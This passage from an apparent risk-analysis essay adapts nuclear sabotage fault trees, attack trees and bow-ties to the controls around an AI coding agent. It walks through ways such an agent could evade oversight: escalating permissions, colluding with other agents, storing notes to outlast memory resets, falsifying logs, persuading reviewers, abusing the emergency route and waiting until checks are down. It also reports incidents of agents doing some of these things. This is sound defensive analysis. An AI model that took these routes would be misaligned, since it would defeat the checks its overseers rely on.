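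The last step turns a list of ways to cause harm into a list of ways to prevent it. Suppose a saboteur can cause harm, H, by getting into room A, or into both B and C, or into both B and D:

H = A + B·C + B·D

Write A′ for "the saboteur is kept out of A", and so on. To prevent harm, the defender has to break every term. The Boolean complement expresses this by swapping each AND with an OR and each room with its protected version:

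H′ = A′·(B′ + C′)·(B′ + D′) = A′·B′ + A′·C′·D′

The plant can therefore protect either A and B, or A, C and D. Both sets include A because A is enough on its own. Each set is minimal, meaning that removing any room from it would reopen a route.

A plant may prefer to protect the larger set, C and D, if operators must reach B quickly in an emergency, because locking B could make an accident worse. Varnado and Whitehead tell plants to weigh such safety effects along with the cost of protection and the reliability of the equipment they would depend on.

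In the algebra, a protected room is impossible to enter. Youngblood and Le Blanc (2018), in *Adapting Traditional Logic Modeling Techniques to Address Cyberattack*, allow for protection that sometimes fails by requiring at least two protected elements in every combination. One of their examples has 96 combinations of three events each, and protecting a particular set of 14 events meets this requirement. In the four-room example, the plant would have to protect B, C and D so that both rooms in each pair are protected. A's term has only one element, so protecting other rooms can't give it a second layer. The plant would have to put two separate barriers around A or move some of A's equipment elsewhere.

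### A fixed attacker instead of an attack rate

Without some limit on the saboteur's abilities, the analyst would have to plan for an attack by an army. Nuclear regulators set this limit with a design basis threat, a description of the attackers that a plant must be able to withstand. The analyst removes from the tree any act that those attackers could not carry out. This method does not require an estimate of how often such people attack nuclear plants, which is useful because terrorism experts still dispute whether anyone can make one.

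The conclusion is then that protecting these areas stops this attacker, if the tree is right. Protecting them may not stop a slightly better equipped attacker, and the tree doesn't show whether the protection is worth its cost. Somebody still has to decide how much protection to demand, and people disagree about that. In June 2026 the NRC proposed replacing many prescriptive security rules with a performance-based framework that focuses on "credible risks". The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), objected that plant owners could then dramatically weaken their defences.

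A company could write a similar description of its AI agent. It might assume that the agent knows all the company's code and can retry thousands of times, exchange notes with other agents, and persuade one employee but not two. These are strong assumptions, but the company can debate them without guessing how often the agent will misbehave.

Varnado and Whitehead recommend building the whole tree before removing any acts, so that the tree remains valid if the threat changes. This advice matters more for AI because an upgrade can suddenly change an agent's abilities. If the analyst never wrote down "agent persuades two reviewers" because the old model was a poor persuader, nobody will be reminded to reconsider it when the new model arrives.

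### Permissions in place of rooms

For an AI agent, the natural replacement for a room is a permission. Suppose the coding agent may always propose changes, and the harm to prevent is code going live that no person has reviewed. Four further permissions matter:

| Permission | What the agent can do with it |
|---|---|
| A | Write directly to the live system |
| B | Merge changes into the main code, which then goes live |
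| C | Approve changes through a reviewer's account |
| D | Edit the rule that every merge needs an approval |

The agent can cause the harm with A, with B and C, or with B and D, so the algebra is the same as for the rooms. If the company withholds A and B, a person has to merge every change and can read it first. If it withholds A, C and D, the agent can merge its own changes, but only after a person has approved them. Both are reasonable ways to run a software team, and the company can choose between them without knowing any miss rates.

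The analogy is weaker in several respects. One is that an agent can sometimes use one permission to acquire another. Suppose the settings page behind D also controls who may merge. An agent with D can then give itself B, so D alone is enough:

H = A + D + B·C

Withholding A and B no longer works. The company must now withhold A, B and D, or A, C and D. Rooms can have this problem too if one contains the keys to the others, but it is much more common in software. Before taking the complement, an analyst should work out everything the agent could obtain from each permission, then everything it could obtain from those, and so on until nothing new appears.

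Agents can also pool their permissions. If one agent can merge and another can approve, they can cause the harm together even though neither could alone. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 show that agents can coordinate in ways nobody approved. It is safer to treat agents that can exchange messages as a single agent with all their permissions.

Finally, software boundaries can have flaws that nobody knows about. Checking a sandbox (a restricted environment for running code) for ways out is much harder than checking a room for a second door, and a capable agent may find one before the company does. Withholding a permission also means closing every way of getting it. Youngblood and Le Blanc make this point about signals in a plant. If someone could corrupt a signal either on site or over the network, protecting it means blocking both routes. Similarly, removing a deployment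 key from the agent's settings achieves little if a copy is still in an old log file.

### Including concealment in the tree

Youngblood and Le Blanc also show how to model an attacker who deceives the operators. In their example, hot nitric acid passes through a cooler on its way to a chemical reactor. A sensor measures the acid's temperature, and a controller uses the reading to adjust the flow of cooling water. If an attacker feeds the controller a false low reading, the controller cuts the cooling and the acid reaches the reactor too hot.

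An alert operator might notice the attack, so Youngblood and Le Blanc look for combinations of attacker actions that cause the damage while every display looks normal. An attacker who falsifies the controller's reading must also falsify the temperature display and the display of the signal sent to the cooling valve, for a total of three actions. If the attacker instead raises the controller's target temperature, they must falsify three displays, for a total of four actions.

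Protecting one of those displays would give the operators a chance to see the problem and act, although it wouldn't keep the acid cool. A log that an AI agent cannot edit has the same value. The agent in AISI's tests that edited the record of its earlier activity to look harmless was trying to add this kind of element, a false record, to its route. An analyst can build one tree for "harm occurs" and another for "harm occurs and the records look normal", and then decide which the company has the resources to prevent.

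### Routes nobody listed

The complement blocks every route in the tree, but it may not block routes the tree omits. The NRC admitted in 1975 that it could not prove its study included every important accident sequence, though it thought a serious omission unlikely. That judgment is fair for pipes and pumps, where the analysts had over 20 years of experience to draw on, but it is harder to defend for an AI system that may be looking for omissions.

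Varnado and Ortiz warn that results can be "very analyst-dependent", because each analyst may overlook different things or stop at a different level of detail. They proposed a library of ready-made trees for common reactor types, pumps and valves, which an analyst could adapt to a particular plant. This works because reactors have a lot in common. A similar library for AI agents would be useful, but it would need constant updating because companies keep changing the tools they connect to their agents.

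The permissions example shows that one omission from the tree can leave a company exposed even when the algebra is correct. Suppose an engineer sets up a bot that automatically merges any approved change. An agent with C can now propose a change, approve it and wait for the bot, so C alone is enough. If the company withheld A, B and D, it is now exposed. It is still protected if it withheld A, C and D, but only by luck, because nobody considered the bot when choosing which permissions to withhold.

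Evans (2020), in *Using Vital Area Identification Insights in Sabotage Security Effectiveness Evaluation*, points out that grouping acts by location obscures the individual pieces of equipment in each area. It can also lead analysts to assume that sabotage in one area has no effect on another, when equipment in both may depend on a single support system. Evans recommends walking through the plant to check. The software equivalent is to log in with the agent's account and see what it can reach, which may differ from what the architecture diagram shows.

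### What happens after a breach

The standard analysis stops once the saboteur has reached a full set of areas. Cohn, Sandt and colleagues (2022) criticize security analysts in *A Dynamic, Integrated Approach to Vital Area Identification* for treating core damage as imminent after the sabotage of any vital area, even if other equipment could do the same job. A software company would make the same simplification if it counted a harmful merge as a disaster when it could reverse the change within a minute.

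Cohn and colleagues are developing a dynamic version. They first identify the components where an attacker's action could endanger the plant, then generate the orders in which the attacker could sabotage them. For each order, they examine how the reactor's condition changes over time and whether the remaining equipment could save it. They include only the sequences that could lead to core damage in the security analysis.

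This should make the results more realistic, and it drops the assumption that the attacker always acts in the most damaging order. But it brings back some uncertainty that the older method avoided, because a sequence now counts as harmless if the simulated rescue arrives in time. With an AI agent, the company would have to know how quickly the agent can act and whether it can interfere with the rescue. If the company doesn't know, it is safer to assume the most damaging order.

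### Searching for missing routes with STPA

Cohn and colleagues use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find the components in the first step. This method represents a system as a set of controllers, which may be people, teams or programs, that give commands and receive feedback. Analysts look for ways the commands could fail to keep the system safe, which can happen even when nothing breaks.

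*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to an AI agent that does research inside the company that built it. Nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy. Other AI models monitor its work, a human auditor examines suspicious cases, and a program resets its memory between tasks. The loss to prevent is theft of the company's code.

After defining the losses and hazards, Mylius maps who can command what and which feedback they get. For each command, the analyst then considers four ways it could lead to harm:

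- nobody gives it when it is needed
- somebody gives it and it causes harm
- it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order
- it lasts too long or stops too soon

The final stage is to work out why each of these might happen.

For example, the command to shut the agent down could come too late even though the monitors have detected the theft, because managers want the research finished and the security staff lack the authority to overrule them.

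In another of Mylius's scenarios, the agent leaves notes to itself by making small changes to files it has legitimate access to. The memory reset doesn't affect the files, so the agent can carry a plan from one task to the next. This exposes a weakness in the permissions approach, because "may edit project files" looks harmless on a list of permissions. Mylius also considers a scenario in which the agent persuades an auditor to pass suspicious work, which requires both a persuadable auditor and a channel for the agent to communicate with them.

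These are useful additions to a fault tree. For example, the analyst can add "agent stores notes in project files" as an act, list the permissions that make it possible, and take the complement again. STPA is better for finding possible routes, and the tree is better for working out which sets of protections would block them all, so it makes sense to use both.

There is little evidence that STPA finds more routes than other methods. Mylius worked through four unsafe commands for one of 18 hazards, chose them as illustrations, and acknowledges that another systematic method might find the same causes. The safety analysis Mylius started from was a sketch and was not presented as complete. Mylius also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in its services. Correcting these defects early would probably have prevented at least four major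 incidents. The pilot is encouraging, but it concerned the reliability of those services, not an agent trying to get around its controls.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a typical AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. In one of their scenarios, the command to stop the agent arrives after the damage because the warning or the decision took too long. They note that Anthropic and OpenAI have described monitoring that reviews an agent's session after it ends, so a warning may arrive when the code is already in use. Every part of such a system can work as intended, and an ordinary fault tree can easily omit the problem because it does not represent timing.

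Carlucci and colleagues rejected fault trees and bow-ties for this work, partly because these methods trace harm to the failure of individual parts. That objection is too sweeping, since the basic events of a sabotage tree are deliberate acts. Their other objection, that these methods need a clear triggering event, is stronger because a company may lose control of an agent through many small decisions, none of which would look like the start of an accident.

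STPA also depends on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts would plausibly produce different sets of hazards from the same documents, and they haven't confirmed that their findings occur in practice. They used a language model to propose candidate scenarios, and Mylius expects such models to take on more of this work. That would save a lot of labour, but a company should be careful about asking a model to list the ways it could itself escape control, because a scheming model could leave out the ones most likely to work.

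STPA can also produce more results than anyone can use. Sandt, Williams and Aldemir (2022), in *Technique for Managing STPA Results in Physical Security Applications*, want to use it for new reactor designs that have no earlier safety analysis to draw on, and they propose ranking areas by how often they appear in the results. The ranking is a workable way to decide where to look first but a poor measure of danger. An area can appear often simply because the analyst described it in more detail, and an area that appears only once can still give an attacker a route in.

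Even a complete list goes out of date. Carlucci and colleagues describe a pattern in which exceptions to an agent's permissions gradually build up, each reasonable when someone granted it. The company in the example could first withhold A, C and D, then grant D for a week to fix a broken setting and forget to revoke it. It should recalculate its protection sets whenever it grants a permission, even a temporary one.

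## Adding the attacker's choice of route

Withholding the right permissions blocks every listed route at once, but a company can't always do that. It may need the emergency route for urgent fixes, for example. If several routes stay open, the risk depends on which one the hazard takes. A fault tree gives each route a frequency, usually based on past operation, whereas an attack tree models an attacker who compares the routes and picks one.

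### Attack trees

Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, popularised attack trees in the late 1990s. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses a safe as an example. The root of the tree is the attacker's goal, opening the safe. The branches below it are ways to do that: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or tamper with its installation so that it opens easily later. Learning the combination divides further into finding it written down and getting it from the owner. The leaves, where the branches end, are actions an attacker can choose.

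Most of the gates in this tree are OR gates, but overhearing the combination needs an AND gate because the attacker must both listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it.

The analyst then gives each leaf a value. The simplest values are "possible" and "impossible", and in Schneier's sample tree they leave two attacks, cutting the safe open and bribing the owner. Costs are more informative. An OR gate costs as much as its cheapest child, and an AND gate costs the sum of its children:

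cost of OR = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

cost of AND = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Working up from the leaves with these two rules gives the price of the cheapest attack on the whole system.

The rules can give the wrong cost when one action serves two purposes. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) points out that attack trees and fault trees aren't strictly trees, because a branch can have several parents. Suppose a burglar must get through a street door and an office door. Picking each lock costs $400, and a stolen master key that opens both costs $500. The AND rule adds the cheapest way through each door and gives $800, but the burglar can get through both for $500. An analyst can avoid this error by listing the minimal sets of actions that achieve the goal and pricing each set as a whole.

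The values also depend on who is attacking, so different parts of the same tree matter for different attackers. Schneier tells analysts to consider an attacker's skill, access, money and tolerance of risk. Organised criminals will pay for expensive attacks and risk prison, while bored graduate students usually won't resort to bribery or blackmail.

This is also true of the coding agent. An outsider without an account cannot carry out the step "Mark the change as urgent", but the agent can do it by entering one word in a form. Money is a poor measure of how hard a route is for an AI agent, which can write a thousand persuasive messages for very little money. The number of attempts it needs, or the chance that someone notices, would usually be a better measure.

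### Moving to the next route

In Schneier's example, the cheapest way to open the safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, which costs $20,000. The safe's owner could pay this person more, so that a successful bribe would cost $80,000. The cheapest attack would then rise only to $60,000, because the attacker would, Schneier supposes, hire thugs to make threats instead.

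In general, if the cheapest route costs c₁ and the next cheapest costs c₂, a defence that adds d to the cheapest route makes the whole attack more expensive by

min(d, c₂ − c₁)

Here d is $60,000 and the gap between the routes is $40,000, so the last $20,000 of resistance to bribery achieves nothing. To gain more, the owner has to protect against threats as well. A passive hazard doesn't switch routes like this, so fitting a better pump doesn't make the valve next to it more likely to stick.

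Schneier found that people often worry about the wrong part of a system. Users of the email encryption program PGP debated whether to choose keys of 1,024 or 2,048 bits, although an attacker could much more easily record the victim's keystrokes. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (Frempong-Kore, Sahay and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a Norwegian dam in April 2025, in which hackers opened the floodgates and released about 7.2 million litres of water over four hours. The river was low and nobody was hurt. Stronger concrete would not have stopped the hackers, because they got in through a web-accessible control panel with a weak password.

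The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a similar pattern in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. Suppose programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy, and as it becomes more capable it starts planning to give them heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, and the AI turns to cocaine. They penalise all the drugs they can list, and it looks into inventing a new one. After a few more patches, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. Each time, the AI settles on the unpenalised option most similar to the forbidden one.

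The safecracker moves to a branch that the analyst has already drawn and priced, whereas Yudkowsky's AI moves to one that nobody had thought of, often because its abilities have grown since the last patch. An attack tree can predict displacement only among the routes it lists, so the cost of an attack calculated from it is at best an upper limit.

Yudkowsky expects the pattern to recur if the AI is searching for ways to reach a goal and has too many options for anyone to list. It wouldn't happen in noughts and crosses, where a programmer who bans the centre square can check every other square. He therefore recommends that an AI choose only from approved kinds of action, instead of from everything nobody has banned. Withholding permissions by default applies the same idea.

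In the discussion below the entry, a commenter named Paul doubts that anyone would build an AI to maximise something and then add exceptions, which he says "looks totally doomed". His objection to the story about happiness is reasonable, but it is weaker for barriers around existing agents, because companies do patch those one prohibition at a time. Shaffer Shane and colleagues' collection of incidents includes an agent that found another way to delete files after a block stopped its first attempt. A barrier analyst should expect the same from any hazard that keeps searching after it is blocked.

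### An OR gate for chance and an OR gate for choice

Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga (2021), in *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees*, trace attack trees to "threat logic trees", which Weiss introduced in 1991 and which resembled fault trees. They show that the basic versions of attack trees and fault trees have the same structure, logic and minimal cut sets, which is why engineers could turn a nuclear plant's safety analysis into a sabotage tree.

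The two kinds of tree differ in how they combine probabilities at an OR gate. Suppose three independent events could each cause the harm, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. In a fault tree, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 minus the chance that none does:

1 − (1 − 0.1)(1 − 0.2)(1 − 0.3) = 1 − 0.504 = 0.496

If the same numbers are an attacker's chances of success by three routes, and the attacker gets one attempt, the best choice is the route with the highest chance:

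max(0.1, 0.2, 0.3) = 0.3

Budde and colleagues' example gives 0.455 when analyzed as a fault tree and 0.35 when analyzed as an attack tree. They say many reviews overlook this difference.

A deliberate attacker limited to one attempt is less likely to succeed (0.3) than the fault tree's events are to cause the failure by chance (0.496), because any of the three events can happen by chance, while the attacker tries only one route. If the attacker can make three independent attempts by the best route, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66, which is higher than the fault tree's 0.496. The figure of 0.3 also assumes that the attacker knows which route is best. An attacker who picks a route at random has a 0.2 chance of success.

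Budde and colleagues give two reasons for using the maximum. An attacker may choose the most promising attack rather than try everything. Attack probabilities are also very hard to know, partly because nobody can count undiscovered weaknesses, whereas failure rates for machine parts are easier to estimate.

The time needed to satisfy an AND gate is also different with an attacker. Two components wear out in parallel, so the time until both have failed is the longer of their two lifetimes. A burglar who has to switch off an alarm and then quiet a dog needs the sum of the two times. An AI agent that can run many copies of itself may be able to work on both steps at once, as with the components, which matters if the company is counting on having time to respond.

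The attacker's figure can also be much higher than the figure for chance. In the example with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, every event had a full opportunity to occur. In many systems, chance instead sends each demand down one route, and rarely down the weakest. If a share wᵢ of demands takes route i, and the barriers on that route fail with probability pᵢ, the overall chance of harm per demand is the weighted average w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ. For any set of shares and independent routes,

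weighted average ≤ maximum ≤ 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

An attacker with one attempt is therefore less likely to succeed than a random process that tries every route, and at least as likely to succeed as one that picks a single route. Before comparing a fault tree's result with an attack tree's, an analyst has to check which of these processes the fault tree describes. A leaf's number in a fault tree is the probability that an event happens, whereas in an attack tree it is usually the probability that an action works if somebody tries it.

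### The coding agent chooses the emergency route

When the coding agent's route is left to chance, it is seldom the emergency route, so the average probability that an error passes all the barriers is only about 0.000105. If the agent instead sends every harmful change by the emergency route, the probability is 0.005, about 48 times higher.

With 200 harmful errors a year, the expected number of events rises from 0.021 to 1 a year, and the chance of at least one event in a given year rises from about 2% to 63%. Only the probability of the basic event "change takes the emergency route" has changed, rising from 0.001 to 1, while every barrier is as strong as before.

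The agent may choose this route even if it can't tell which of its changes are harmful. If it has learned that urgent changes go live sooner, and its score depends on finishing tasks quickly, it may mark everything as urgent. All its unintentional mistakes will then skip the release check along with its good work.

The choice of route also changes which improvements are worth buying. The table compares three of them, giving expected events per year.

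| Improvement | Errors fall on routes by chance | Agent always uses the weakest route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.021 | 1.0 |
| Halve the release check's miss rate, from 0.02 to 0.01 | 0.011 | 1.0 |
| Add a quick release check to the emergency route, with a miss rate of 0.2 | 0.0202 | 0.2 |
| Close the emergency route | 0.020 | 0.020 |

If the agent is passive, the company should improve the release check, which almost halves the risk, and ignore the emergency route. If the agent chooses its route, improving the release check doesn't reduce the risk because, as with the bribe, the attacker isn't using the route being strengthened. A crude check on the emergency route, one that misses a fifth of errors, then removes four-fifths of the risk.

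These figures are a worst case only for the choice of route. They still use constant miss rates that the company measured on ordinary errors, and they assume that nobody reacts. If the agent marked all its changes as urgent, there would be about a thousand times as many "emergencies" as usual, and somebody would probably ask why. An agent that marked only its harmful changes as urgent would be much harder to notice, but it would need to know which changes were harmful.

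An analyst who doesn't know whether the agent is adaptive can calculate both columns. If the same improvement is best in both, the analyst can choose it without resolving that uncertainty.

### Adding the defender's moves

A basic attack tree shows what an attacker can do but has no separate place for what the defender does about it. Some extensions add a single layer of defences. An attack-defence tree goes further and allows either side to counter the other's actions, to any depth. For the emergency route, one branch might contain these moves:

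- The agent marks a change as urgent to avoid the release check.
- The company requires an engineer to confirm that there is an outage.
- The agent triggers a false outage alert to convince the engineer.
- The company accepts alerts only from a monitor that the agent can't influence.

An action succeeds if its side takes it and no counter to it succeeds. The analyst works backwards from the last move. If the company has the independent monitor, the false alert fails, so the engineer's confirmation works and the agent can't avoid the release check. Without the monitor, the false alert defeats the confirmation and the agent gets through.

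In *Attack—Defense Trees and Two-Player Binary Zero-Sum Extensive Form Games Are Equivalent*, Kordy, Mauw and colleagues (2010) prove that attack-defence trees are equivalent to a class of two-player games. The players move in turn, and each game ends with one winning and the other losing. Any attack-defence tree can be converted into such a game, and any such game into a tree. One side can force a win in the game exactly when it has a set of actions in the tree that succeeds whatever the other side does.

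OR gates translate easily into games because they are choices for the player trying to reach the goal. Games have no direct equivalent of an AND gate, so Kordy and colleagues make it a choice for the opponent. If a burglar must both switch off the alarm and open the safe, the defender can stop the burglary by blocking either task. In the game, the defender therefore chooses the task, and the burglar must be able to complete whichever one the defender picks.

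The result gives an analyst a stricter standard for a set of defences, which must work against every reply in the tree and not just the attack the analyst expects. It also means that people who draw attack-defence trees can use existing methods from game theory. In a finite game of this kind, one side can always force a win, so the analysis always gives a definite answer.

That definiteness is also a weakness, because actions in the proof have no costs or probabilities. The false alert counts as a working move whether it would fool the engineer half the time or once in a million attempts. If defences cost nothing, the company should adopt all of them, so the proof can't help a manager choose among them on a limited budget. Kordy and colleagues leave costs and gains to future work, along with games in which both sides can lose, as when a failed attack still damages the defender.

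They also leave out incomplete and imperfect information, which is the most serious gap when the AI is scheming. A company can respond to a false alert only if it can tell that the alert might be false. A scheming system would try to hide which moves it had made, and even that it was an opponent. Choosing defences under this uncertainty requires a different type of game model.

In 2021, Budde and colleagues surveyed the available tools and found several methods that combine fault trees with attack trees, but none of the combined methods they compared included defences against attacks. An analysis of the coding agent needs all three, because the agent can make honest mistakes or choose its route, and the company can respond. The analyst can do the calculations separately for a system this small, but a large system would need better tools.

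### Bow-ties that include an intruder

The chemical and oil industries had to add attackers to their existing diagrams. Their standard method, process hazard analysis, lists what could go wrong in a plant, what would follow and which safeguards would prevent it. *Cybersecurity Consideration in Process Hazard Analysis* (Cormier and Ng, 2018) notes that the method generally considers unintentional causes, such as human error and equipment failure. Meanwhile, plants had replaced pneumatic and analogue controls with networked computers.

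In 2017, hackers installed malware known as Triton on the safety system of a refinery that the British government said was in Saudi Arabia, according to Hart Energy. A refinery's safety system is separate from its everyday controls and shuts the process down when something goes badly wrong. An indictment summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that the hackers meant to stop the safety system from working while everything appeared normal. Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the safety system shut the refinery down twice. Because the hackers attacked the barrier itself, a bow-tie that gave the safety system a constant failure rate would have been wrong from the moment they got in.

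O'Brien and Duck (2022), in *Cyber-Related Process Hazard Analysis*, say that safety-system malware in 2017 intensified the industry's discussion of the problem. They describe an approach at the oil company Shell, where Duck works. Analysts keep the ordinary bow-tie and add each barrier's computer vulnerabilities to it as "escalation factors", which CCPS and EI call degradation factors. If an attacker could trigger the cause and undermine every barrier in a scenario that might kill someone, the company should try to add at least one barrier without such a vulnerability, such as a pressure relief valve.

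*Security process hazard analysis review* (Marszal, 2016) describes a simpler version of this test, which predates Triton. The analyst takes each scenario from a plant's existing analysis and assumes that an intruder has taken over the control computers. The analyst marks the cause as "hackable" if the intruder could bring it about, and each safeguard as hackable if the intruder could disable it. The scenario is hackable only if the cause and all the safeguards are.

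Marszal's example is a reactor in which hydrogen removes impurities from a chemical. The reaction gives off heat, and a controlled flow of cool hydrogen keeps the temperature down. If the flow stops, the rising heat and the reaction speed each other up until the vessel or its pipes fail. An intruder could close the hydrogen valve. Two of the three safeguards rely on operators responding to alarms, and the intruder could switch off the alarms and freeze the display at its last normal reading. The third is an automatic shutdown that runs on a computer, so the intruder could disable that too.

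The whole scenario is therefore hackable. If it might kill one worker, Marszal's sample criteria require the second of four levels of computer security, which the plant can reach by ordinary means. If it might release a toxic cloud and kill several people off-site, they require the fourth level, which is very difficult to achieve. In that case it may be better to add a safeguard that no computer controls. A relief valve can't stop this reaction, so Marszal adds an analogue copy of the automatic shutdown, with its own temperature sensor and an electrical relay. The intruder could still close the hydrogen valve, but could not hack the analogue shutdown to prevent it.

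This method needs no estimate of how often intruders attack, and it reuses work already done at the plant. But it can miss scenarios that deserve attention. Suppose a cause occurs by chance once in ten years, and a relief valve fails on 1% of demands. The expected frequency is one accident in a thousand years. The method treats this scenario as not hackable because an intruder can't disable the relief valve. But the intruder can trigger the cause at will, with a 1% chance of an accident each time. The method also drops any scenario whose cause isn't hackable, even though an intruder could disable the safeguards and wait for the cause to occur by itself.

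*Cyber LOPA* (2020) replaces the yes-or-no marks with probabilities from attack trees. In its worked example, a direct attack makes the plant's ordinary control system fail with probability 0.033. If the attacker goes through an already compromised safety system, the probability is about 0.28. These probabilities are only as accurate as the analysts' estimates for each step, but they show how much an intruder's route can matter even when the target is the same.

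Frempong-Kore and colleagues applied both an ordinary and an attacker's analysis to a dam's spillway gates. They found that an attacker could feed the controller a falsely low water level and suppress the alarms at the same time. The ordinary analysis already included both faults, but separately. Together, the faults keep the gates closed while the reservoir rises and the operators see nothing unusual. Frempong-Kore and colleagues conclude that the bow-tie remains valid but needs a further check for weaknesses that its barriers share.

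### Marking the barriers around an AI agent

Marszal's marks are easy to apply to the coding agent. The agent writes the code, so it can cause the accident. It may also be able to disable the tests, avoid the release check and mislead the reviewer. If it can do all three, the scenario is hackable, and the company should look for a barrier that the agent can't affect.

Such barriers are harder to find for software than for a chemical plant. In *Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity*, Marszal and McGlone (2019) write that there have been few physically damaging cyberattacks partly because many plant safeguards are older than computers. Pressure itself opens a relief valve, whatever the control room's screens show. Almost every barrier around a coding agent is either a program or a person reading a screen. The nearest equivalent to the relief valve would be something like a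 backup on a disconnected disk, which still works when every log and report is false.

Marszal treats a person's handling of mechanical equipment as safe from hacking if no computer is connected to the equipment. That is sensible when the intruder controls only the plant's computers. But an AI agent can also write to people, as the one in AISI's tests did when it pressured a software maintainer. An analyst should therefore mark a human barrier as safe only if the agent cannot reach or mislead the person involved.

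### What the tree still holds fixed

An attack tree represents the attacker's choice of route, but the analyst still sets the values in advance. Schneier warns that these values change over time as attacks become easier and as analysts learn more. For an AI agent, they can change overnight when the company upgrades the model or when somebody publishes a way out of a sandbox, which turns "escape the sandbox" from nearly impossible to very easy. O'Brien and Duck recommend repeating the analysis whenever the safety system or the threats change. A company with an AI agent should count every new model as a change in the threats.

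*Continuous Quantitative Risk Management in Smart Grids Using Attack Defense Trees* (Rios, Rego and colleagues, 2020) offers a partial solution. Its method starts with estimates for each attack and defence, then updates them once the company has chosen its suppliers and again from monitoring data while the system is running. It assumes a "smart adversary" who seeks the greatest risk and a "smart defender" who seeks the smallest. A trial on an energy-saving system in a real smart building showed that such updating is feasible. Updating keeps the estimates more current, but it doesn't add routes that nobody has drawn, and it depends on monitoring data that an adaptive hazard may be able to influence.

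Updating between attacks also misses what an attacker learns during an attack. Suppose the agent's first attempt by the emergency route succeeds with probability 0.005, and each rejection comes with an explanation that doubles its chance on the next attempt. Over five attempts its chances are 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 15%. A tree with a constant leaf value of 0.005 gives 2.5%. The doubling is invented, but this kind of feedback is normal in software, where a failed test usually comes with a description of the error. A company could give the agent less detail about why a check failed, but honest work that failed a check would then take longer to fix.

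The tree also assumes that the analyst knows what the attacker wants. Schneier draws a separate tree for each goal, because reading someone's email and forging their signature call for different attacks. A scheming system's goal may be unknown. The analyst can instead put the harm to be prevented at the root and assume that the agent takes the route most likely to cause it. This will often be too pessimistic, since an agent that only pursues a better score has no reason to prefer the most harmful route. The assumption is still sensible for deciding which routes to close, as long as the result isn't treated as a forecast.

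## Checking whether barriers can fail together

For each route the coding agent could take, the analyst multiplies the miss rates of the barriers along it. The tests miss 10% of errors and review misses 5%, so the analyst calculates that 0.5% get past both. This is correct if reviewers catch the errors that the tests missed as often as they catch errors in general. If the errors that the tests miss tend to be harder for reviewers to catch, the true figure is higher.

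Even when two barriers' miss rates are known, the share of errors that both miss could be anything from zero up to the smaller of the two rates. On the ordinary route, the release check misses 0.02 of errors, and the tests and the reviewer might miss all of those errors too. The three barriers together would then also miss 0.02, and the company would have about four harmful events a year instead of one in 48 years, even though all three miss rates were correct.

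### The beta-factor model

Multiplying failure probabilities works well for parts that wear out separately but badly for parts that share a weakness. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of a DC-10 airliner with three hydraulic lines, any of which could back up the others. All three ran through the same part of the fuselage, so one accident destroyed them all.

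The standard correction is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each barrier's failures have a cause that defeats both barriers at once, and that the rest are independent. If each barrier misses a fraction q of errors, then

joint miss rate ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If two barriers each fail with probability 0.05 and their failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.0025. If they share a tenth of their failures, that probability rises to 0.005 + 0.045² ≈ 0.0070, nearly three times as high, with the shared failures contributing 0.005.

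Adding barriers does little to prevent failures that all the barriers share. A third barrier of the same quality would reduce the joint miss rate twentyfold if all three were independent. If a tenth of each barrier's failures are common to all three, the rate only falls from 0.0070 to about 0.0051. The company would gain more by finding out what the barriers share.

For pumps, engineers can estimate β from records of how often two pumps failed for the same reason. β depends on the pumps and how they are maintained, such as whether both use the same oil. When the hazard is an adaptive AI system, β also depends on what information the system has.

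Suppose the tests and the reviewer both ignore a folder that normally contains only machine-generated files. One harmful error in 200 happens to land there, which gives the β of 0.1 used above. If the agent learns that nobody objects to changes in that folder, it may put more of its work there.

| Share of errors in the ignored folder | Each barrier misses | Both miss | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.0070 | 0.10 |
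| 0.05 | 0.093 | 0.052 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.96 |

As β approaches 1, the second barrier adds almost nothing. The individual miss rates also rise, so an analyst who sets β to 1 but keeps q at 0.05 will still underestimate the risk.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a more general formula for AI systems that write software and AI systems that check it. It also works for two barriers. If they miss an error of type x with probabilities m₁(x) and m₂(x), independently for any given type, then

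joint miss rate = (average of m₁) × (average of m₂) + covariance of m₁ and m₂

The covariance is positive when the same types of error are hard for both barriers. All these averages depend on how common each type of error is. An adaptive hazard can change these frequencies, so a previously measured covariance may no longer apply.

### Waiting for a weak moment

An average miss rate also doesn't show how much a barrier's performance varies from day to day. Suppose that on the emergency route, which skips the release check, the automated tests are out of action on 10% of days and human review on 5%. Suppose also that the outages are independent and that both barriers otherwise work perfectly. Their average miss rates are 0.1 and 0.05, as before, and an error on a random day passes both barriers with probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005.

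If the agent can tell when review is down and saves its harmful changes for those days, each change passes with probability 0.1. If it can also tell when the tests are down, it can wait for a day when both are down, and then its changes are certain to pass. Such days come about twice a year, so the agent has a 14% chance of getting one within a month and an 84% chance within a year.

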